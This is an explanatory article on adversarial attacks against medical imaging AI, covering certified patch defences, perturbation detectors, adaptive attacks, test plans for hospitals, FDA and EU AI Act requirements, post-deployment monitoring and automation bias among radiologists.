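Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a certified defence against adversarial patches that works with any classifier.

The defence covers parts of the image with masks, which it arranges so that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever the patch is. If neighbouring masks are s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. For an image 224 pixels wide and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the area, a six-by-six grid has s = 33 and masks of 64 by 64 pixels. The program then works in two rounds:

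1. It classifies the image 36 times, with one mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. If the minority answer never changes, the program returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks, M, hides the whole patch, so with M in place the classifier receives only clean pixels. Its label is then correct whatever the second mask covers, and the correct label passes the second round. A wrong label fails that round because M is also one of the second masks, and applying it hides the patch and restores the correct label. This holds even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

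On photographs of a thousand kinds of object, the defended model classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. It certified 62.1% of the labelled test images against any square patch covering 2% of the picture. Certification requires the correct label, so a doctor cannot use it to check whether a new patient's image is protected.

The guarantee also depends on the assumed size and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues certified 59.0% of images against a patch covering 3% of the picture and 20.5% against one covering a quarter of it. In a smaller test, they certified 63.2% of images against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each. To allow for several patches, the program must try every combination of that many masks. A lens sticker with six dots would require about 1.9 million combinations in the first round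 alone, and the masks might cover most of the picture.

### When the mask hides the lesion

A mask large enough to hide any patch can also hide a small lesion. If a chest X-ray 40 cm wide is reduced to 224 pixels across, each 64-pixel mask spans about 11 cm. Any nodule less than 5.7 cm across is then completely hidden by at least one mask.

The defence would miss the nodule in an unaltered X-ray with one such nodule, even if the classifier read every masked version correctly. Most masks leave the nodule visible, so the classifier answers "nodule" for most versions. It answers "healthy" when the mask covers the nodule. In the second round, the nodule stays hidden under that mask, so the classifier answers "healthy" for every extra mask and the program returns "healthy". The method is unsuited to this task because it relies on the correct answer remaining visible when part of the picture is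 covered.

The problem is milder for road signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of sign images with one ordinary network and 4.8% with another. A mask over the middle of a sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look alike. When they trained the networks on masked signs, the certified shares rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, presumably because enough of the symbol often remained visible around the masks for the networks to recognize it. The same training might help with a disease that affects a whole lung, but it can't help when a mask hides the only nodule on an X-ray.

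### Filtering out patches and pacemakers

*Filtered-ViT* tries to remove patches before classification. It replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours, so a few extreme values have little influence. It calculates this median over windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels and gives most weight to the result that best fits the surroundings.

The next stage, derandomised smoothing, classifies many partial views of the image, such as narrow vertical strips, and takes a vote. A patch can change only the votes of strips that it touches. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel-wide patch touches 19 + 32 − 1 = 50 strips if each strip is 19 pixels wide. Each vote that moves from the correct class to a rival reduces the lead by two, so the patch cannot change the result if the correct class leads by more than 100 votes.

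In a test with four patches in the corners of everyday photographs, each covering 1% of the picture, Filtered-ViT had a robust accuracy of 46.3% and a clean accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 31.2% and 63.3% for the best competing model. These figures are probably not guarantees, because the filter can use a map of which parts of the image matter most to the model. A patch might change that map, and therefore the filtering, even in strips the patch does not touch.

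The medical test used natural artefacts instead of attacks. An ordinary model misidentified a pacemaker on a chest X-ray as a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. On a brain MRI, the ordinary model misidentified a dark spot caused by magnetic distortion as small bleeds in 85% of cases, and Filtered-ViT did so in 58%. The paper shows one image of each kind and does not report how often the filter removes real masses or bleeds, which a filter that suppresses small dark spots could well do.

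### Adding noise to expose a perturbation

A hospital can try to detect perturbed images and send them to a person, instead of making the model resist the perturbation. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska detect them by adding weak random noise to an image and checking how much the model's score changes. A perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so noise disrupts it, while a real tumour or pneumonia remains recognizable. A clean image's score might change from 0.95 to 0.93, and an attacked image's score from 0.10 back to 0.80.

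The program repeats this eight times and takes the median. It raises an alarm if the change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in clean images. In tests on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, using three networks and four attacks, it detected 94.8% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones.

The 94.8% detection rate excludes attacks that failed to change the model's answer, which is reasonable if only successful attacks matter. It also excludes images the model misclassified from the start. When the researchers included both for one chest X-ray model, the detection rate was 86.1%.

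A bigger problem is that the attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which left the image just across the boundary between the two classes, where a little noise can easily push it back. An attacker could continue until the score was far into the wrong class. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested a defence based on the opposite observation, that attacked images are unusually stable under small random changes. Both observations can be true, depending on how far the attack goes.

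That defence, which applies a counter-perturbation to images flagged as suspiciously stable, did poorly on the medical vision-language models that Fime and colleagues tested. Under a weak one-step attack on CT images of organs, it lowered one model's accuracy from 66% to 20%. On images of kidney cells, the same type of model scored exactly 32.07% under every attack at every strength, which suggests that it gave every image the same answer.

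### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If the defence adds noise, the attacker averages over noise when computing the perturbation, as the makers of the 3D-printed turtle did for viewing conditions. If there is a detector, the attacker includes it in the calculation by minimizing

J(f(x′), t) + c · S(x′),

where S is the detector's suspicion score and c sets how much weight it gets. The result is a perturbation that produces the target answer t and also looks normal to the detector.

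Saxena et al. and Neethunath et al. both note that adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a specific defence, have broken many published defences. Developers often test a new defence only with existing attacks. Some defences only hide the gradient that attacks such as PGD rely on. They look strong against PGD, but the model is still as easy to fool by trial and error or with a gradient computed on a surrogate model. For this reason, AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradient.

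Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska conclude that nobody could craft an adaptive attack, but they did not test one. The turtle is a reason to doubt their conclusion, since its pattern survived noise and changes of angle and light. *Filtered-ViT* reports no tests with patches designed to get past its filter, and Fime and colleagues used the same attacks with and without the defences. Ma and colleagues did not test their detector against an adaptive attack either.

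Saxena and colleagues computed their test patches on the undefended network, so the 85.7% accuracy they report under attack may be too high. Their certified accuracy of 60.0% holds against any single patch of the assumed size. The adversarially trained models have no separate defence to bypass, and the researchers attacked them directly, so those results are more reliable than the detectors', though Neethunath and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

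### A second photograph, camera or model

Some checks need no new algorithm. There seem to be no published tests of how well they detect attacks, so the table is based on how the attacks work.

| Check | Would it catch a lens sticker? | What else it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second photograph with the same camera, from another angle | Sometimes | Answers that depend on angle or focus | The user can discard the unwelcome answer |
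| Photograph with a second device | Usually, if its lens is clean | Other faults in the first camera | Ink on the skin appears in both pictures |
| Comparison with earlier images | Only if the new answer looks implausible | An erased tumour | A fake nodule looks like a new cancer |
| A different model | Only if the pattern does not transfer | Perturbations tuned to one network | Similar models can make the same mistake |

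Taking a second photograph with a different device is the best check for a sticker on the camera lens. Using the same camera from a new angle is less reliable, because the sticker's dots stay in front of the lens. This can still reveal the sticker some of the time, because the model's outputs for the two photographs would sometimes differ. The first camera sticker, for example, failed in some frames of its makers' videos.

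Using a second model is less dependable, because an attack built for one model can also fool another. Lens stickers transferred to three skin-cancer apps, although Hirano and colleagues' universal patterns mostly failed to fool other networks on chest X-rays. The second model should therefore differ from the first in design, training images and, if possible, pretraining. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska add that an attacker can target the second model too, and that earlier work with this method did well only against visible perturbations.

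Disagreement is also common without an attack. At the rate Zimmermann and colleagues measured with a video dermatoscope, the software would classify a second photograph differently from the first for roughly 750 of 10,000 patients. Most of those lesions are probably borderline, so sending them to a dermatologist is sensible anyway. The software should keep both answers and act on the disagreement.

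### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a hospital performs 100,000 imaging studies a year and somebody alters ten of them. A detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of altered studies, and a specificity of 99%, so it passes 99% of the others. It raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

About 9.5 of 1,009 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real. Staff would investigate about four false alarms every working day and find a real one every five or six weeks. They would probably soon stop looking carefully. At the noise test's false-alarm rate of 3.0%, they would get 3,000 false alarms a year, and about one alarm in 317 would be real. Specificity would have to be about 99.99% for half of the alarms to be real.

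A second detector helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Applying such a detector, with the same accuracy, only to the flagged studies would leave nine true alarms and ten false ones. Two detectors that both react to grainy images would do much worse. A hospital that digitally signs its scans could check the signature to detect changes made after capture, and would hardly need the detector for those.

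Adversarial training has a similar problem. In the skin test, it lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy on unaltered images by 5.5 percentage points, which would mean about 5,500 extra mistakes in 100,000 images. That harm would outweigh the benefit of protecting ten altered images, unless the training also prevented many mistakes on blurred or badly lit images.

A lens sticker is much easier to detect from alarm counts, because it affects every picture from one camera. If a camera takes 20 photographs a day, a detector with 99% specificity normally raises one false alarm a week. If the detector were 95% sensitive to stickers, it would raise 19 alarms a day with a sticker on the lens. A clinic that counted alarms by camera would notice on the first morning. The noise test might not suit this task, since its makers expect it to work less well on patches than on faint perturbations.

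## Testing imaging AI for tampering before and after deployment

Developers usually validate a medical image classifier by running it on images from ordinary patients and counting the correct answers. A hospital can use the result to predict how the software will do on similar, unaltered images. As *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out, a model can behave as expected on such data and still give unintended answers on perturbed inputs.

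The difference lies in who picks the image. Let [C(x) ≠ y] be 1 when the classifier gets image x wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Ordinary validation estimates

the average over (x, y) of [C(x) ≠ y].

An attacker who can turn x into any image in a set A(x) needs only one of them to work, so the error rate that matters is

the average over (x, y) of [C(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in A(x)].

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to photograph a mole, and one of them makes the classifier wrong about every mole. Someone who knows which one can cause the error every time. If clinics choose at random, the error occurs on average once in 1,000 photographs, and a validation study of 500 photographs has a 61% chance of missing it.

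Manufacturers face the same issue with other software faults. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a manufacturer may leave a fault unfixed after ordinary testing because its effect is small or unlikely, but may have to fix the same fault after security testing because somebody could exploit it.

### A test plan

Consider a product for doctors' surgeries that photographs moles with its own camera and refers suspicious ones to a dermatologist. A team could test it in six steps:

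1. State the threat model. For example, the attacker has a minute alone with the camera, cannot inspect the model and wants melanomas classified as benign.
2. Test physical captures as well as altered files. The team photographs lesions through stickers and beside ink marks, using the product's own camera.
3. Add controls, including repeat photographs with a clean lens, a blank film and a film with random dots.
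4. Test the whole product, including its cropping, its image-quality check and its requests to retake a picture.
5. Let the testers adapt. If a defence stops an attack, they learn how the defence works and try to get around it.
6. Report missed disease and false alarms separately, with the number of images behind each figure.

The altered files used in testing should include more than faint noise. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* criticizes most robustness tests for limiting the size of the change to each pixel, although real X-rays differ in the patient's position, the detector and the image processing. It recommends adding tests with images from generative models. A doctor then has to check that the altered images still show the same disease.

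The controls in step 3 show how much of an attack's effect comes from its design. Suppose the team selects 100 melanomas and 100 benign moles that the product classifies correctly with a clean lens, then photographs each again under four conditions:

| Lens | Melanomas missed | Benign moles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 of 100 | 7 of 100 |
| Blank film | 14 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Film with random dots | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
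| Film with designed dots | 60 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Without controls, the team would report an attack success rate of 60%. But random dots cause 20 misses, so the design accounts for only about 40. False alarms also help to distinguish the effect of the design from that of ordinary damage, because smudges increase them and the designed dots reduce them. Oda and Takemoto's physical test of skin-cancer apps used neither a blank film nor random dots as a control.

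Testing the whole product can change the result in either direction. Suppose the quality check rejects 70% of the photographs taken through the designed dots. If the other 30% are as likely to fool the classifier as before, the attack succeeds in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of photographs of melanomas. But when the software rejects a photograph, the nurse will take another through the same lens. If the attempts are independent, at least one of three photographs has a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance of passing the check, and the attack then succeeds for about 39% of the melanomas. The team should therefore count patients instead of photographs.

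Missed disease and false alarms do different kinds of harm and affect different numbers of people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a melanoma. Dots that raise the share of melanomas the product misses from 8% to 60% hide about ten more cancers. A pattern that raises the share of benign moles flagged from 7% to 17% causes about 98 more unnecessary referrals among the other 980 patients. The second attack lowers accuracy about nine times as much, though most people would rather have an unnecessary referral than an undetected melanoma.

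How researchers define a successful attack can hide one of these harms. In the chest X-ray study's test with many diseases, researchers counted an attack as successful only if the classifier missed every disease that was present, regardless of its other predictions. An attack that made the classifier miss one of two diseases and report a third that wasn't there therefore counted as a failure.

### Sixty attempts without a success

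Suppose the testers make 60 independent attempts to fool the product and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, or about 5%.

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. To get the bound below 1%, the testers would need 299 attempts without a success.

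Attempts are often less independent than they look. If testers make three stickers and take 20 photographs through each, they have 60 attempts. But if success depends mostly on the sticker, they have effectively tested only three attacks, and the upper bound on the success rate after no successes in three attempts is 63%.

Even if 60 separately designed stickers all fail, the result gives an upper bound on the success rate only for stickers designed, printed and applied in the same way. A new attacker might use a surrogate model that is closer to the product, or write a word beside the mole. The 60 failures put no upper limit on the success rate of either attack.

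The bound also applies to a single attempt. At 4.9% each, ten independent attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success.

A hospital that reads "no successful attacks" in a penetration test report needs to know what the testers tried, how long they had and what they knew about the product. FDA recommends that these reports include the test's scope, duration and methods, and the testers' expertise and independence from the developers.

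### What the FDA asks of device makers

In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to submissions for new "cyber devices" since March 2023. A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA includes devices that could connect unintentionally, so the definition covers most imaging AI. The manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of its security, and list its software components. Section 524B does not specifically require tests with adversarial images.

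The FDA's current security guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, covers devices that contain AI, but its recommendations are not binding. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the threats to the device, supply evidence that their protections work against those threats, and report the results of vulnerability and penetration tests. Manufacturers should also consider how one attack could harm many patients, as a universal perturbation on an AI server might. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals after release, such as once a year.

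The FDA's recommended tests include "malformed and unexpected inputs" and fuzz testing, in which a program feeds the device large numbers of random or damaged files. These tests are good at finding crashes, but an adversarial image is a valid file that the software processes normally, so a device could pass every fuzz test and still classify a melanoma as benign. The list does not name adversarial examples, so a manufacturer that leaves them out of its threat model could follow the list without testing any. If the manufacturer includes them, the FDA's recommendation to show that its protections work would cover them too.

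The FDA addressed the risk more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft lists "model evasion", which means altering an input to deceive a model, among the threats to AI devices. It recommends that manufacturers explain how their security testing suits the risks of the model. This is closer to asking for adversarial tests, but it is still a recommendation, and the draft sets no minimum number of attacks or pass mark.

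### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the protections of a high-risk system to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe a particular test or set an acceptable success rate, but a manufacturer could hardly show that a measure works without trying some attacks on it. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

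Manufacturers may disagree about when such measures are appropriate. A supplier of CT software could argue that encrypted connections and signed files are enough, since almost nobody can put a designed pattern on a CT slice before the scanner produces it. That argument would not work for a phone app, because someone could place a pattern in front of the camera before the photo is taken.

It is also unclear whether Article 15 covers dishonest users. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a clinic that sends its own photographs to an insurer's software has permission to send them. The passage on adversarial examples has no such limit, so the duty may still apply to the clinic's photographs. Accidental ink marks come under a separate paragraph, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings.

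None of this applies to medical devices yet. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the AI Act because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act's duties for such products were due to start on 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among the products with the later date.

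Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A classifier that goes on sale in 2027 and keeps the same design might therefore never have to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. This deadline could cover systems intended for public hospitals, if the law treats those hospitals as public authorities.

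The duties could also weaken before 2028. The same regulation lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of medical device law, and the German association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The association has an interest in strict rules because it represents testing organizations, which earn money from assessing devices.

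### Acceptance tests and monitoring in hospitals

In May 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. According to the ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), hospitals should set up a group to oversee AI, keep an inventory of the tools and versions in use, and test each tool locally before deployment. They should also decide in advance when to stop using a tool, and monitor it once it is in use for safety problems and for drift, a change in performance as patients, scanners or software change.

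The steps in the announcement do not include a test with deliberately altered images, but a hospital could add one to its local acceptance test. A preview of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which may differ from the adopted text, describes two useful precautions. Local experts agree on acceptable performance before they run the test. They may also run it in a "sandbox", separate from the systems used for patient care, so that an altered image cannot end up in a patient's record. The preview does not cover AI that works only inside the scanner, such as CT reconstruction software, so a hospital would need to test that software another way.

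After deployment, a hospital can use Assess-AI, the College's registry for monitoring AI tools. A language model extracts a label such as "collapsed lung" from each radiology report, with the patient's identity removed, and the registry compares this label with the AI tool's answer. Hospitals can follow their results over time, compare them with national figures and investigate disagreements locally. The registry covers tasks such as finding bleeding inside the skull, collapsed lungs and misplaced tubes.

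If a perturbation fools the AI tool but not the radiologist, the two will disagree. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, 30 of which show a collapsed lung, and its software normally misses three of those. If an attacker then adds a universal perturbation on the server and the software misses 27, staff who track missed disease will notice within a week. Overall accuracy will fall by only 2.4 percentage points, which staff who track nothing else could easily attribute to a change in patients.

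An attack on a single patient would not stand out in these figures, because it would add one miss to a weekly average of three, and the software misses four or more in about 35% of weeks by chance. A stop rule that switches the software off after eight misses in a week would catch the universal perturbation but not the attack on a single patient. Chance alone would trigger the rule only about once every two and a half years.

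Assess-AI also can't detect content tampering that fools the radiologist, because the report and the software then agree. In AuntMinnie's *SIIM* (2026), Tessa Cook, who chaired the committee that wrote the practice parameter, says the College is working on better reference standards through links to electronic health records. If those links included biopsy results and later scans, they could show that a nodule reported by both the radiologist and the software was never there.

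### Incident reports and reading without AI

To investigate suspected tampering, staff need the original image, the copy the AI received, the AI's answer and the software version. Without the AI's copy, they may be unable to tell a perturbation from an ordinary mistake. Hospitals may not keep that copy unless they have asked the supplier to store it.

When a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, a US hospital must report it to the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also report deaths to the FDA by the same deadline. But someone has to suspect the device first. If software misses a bleed and leaves the scan low on the reading list, staff may blame the delay on a busy night. The preview version of the practice parameter recommends that existing peer reviews also look for complications and adverse events that could be related to AI.

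If the hospital switches the software off, doctors have to read the images without it. The preview version of American College of Radiology guidance limits the use of imaging AI to licensed practitioners who can interpret the images unaided. A hospital that follows this guidance has people who can take over, but it also needs enough of them. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 scans a day with AI and 40 without. A department with 400 scans a day then needs eight radiologists normally and ten when the software is off. A pharmacy that offers skin checks may have nobody who can take over, in which case it would have to stop the service and send customers to a doctor.

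Reading scans without AI is a good response to a suspected perturbation, but it doesn't help if somebody has altered what the scans show. In that case, radiologists need copies from the scanner itself or, if the scanner has deleted them, new scans.

### What a human reader adds

A doctor who examines the image can overrule software that a perturbation has fooled. But seeing the software's wrong answer first may make the doctor less reliable because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

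In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them a suggested grade for each that supposedly came from AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct grade.

| Reader's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
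|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong grade does not always mean a missed cancer, because a neighbouring grade may lead to the same treatment. Still, even the very experienced readers graded more than half of these mammograms incorrectly.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists look for lung cancer on chest X-rays with and without answers from a supposed AI. When it called X-rays with cancer normal, the radiologists missed about 3% of the cancers without seeing its answer, about a third when they saw it and believed the hospital would keep it on file, and about a quarter when they saw it and believed the hospital would delete it. This was a small pilot study, but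 the increase was large.

Automation bias also weakens monitoring. In the example with the universal perturbation, suppose radiologists accept the software's answer in a third of the 27 cases it misses. Nine patients get a report that does not mention their collapsed lung, and Assess-AI records those cases as agreement. The other 18 would still trigger the stop rule. If the attack had affected only one patient, there would be a one-in-three chance that Assess-AI recorded no disagreement.

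One countermeasure is to have doctors record their own reading before they see the AI's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The method gives some protection against a manipulated answer, but it also leads doctors to ignore more of the AI's good advice. It can't prevent delays when the software decides which scan the doctor opens first.

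Hospitals can look for automation bias in their own records. The preview version of the practice parameter suggests tracking how often doctors override the AI. Suppose tests on archived cases with confirmed diagnoses show that the software is wrong in 5% of cases, but doctors using it override only 1% of its results. Even if every override is correct, the doctors are accepting four-fifths of its mistakes.
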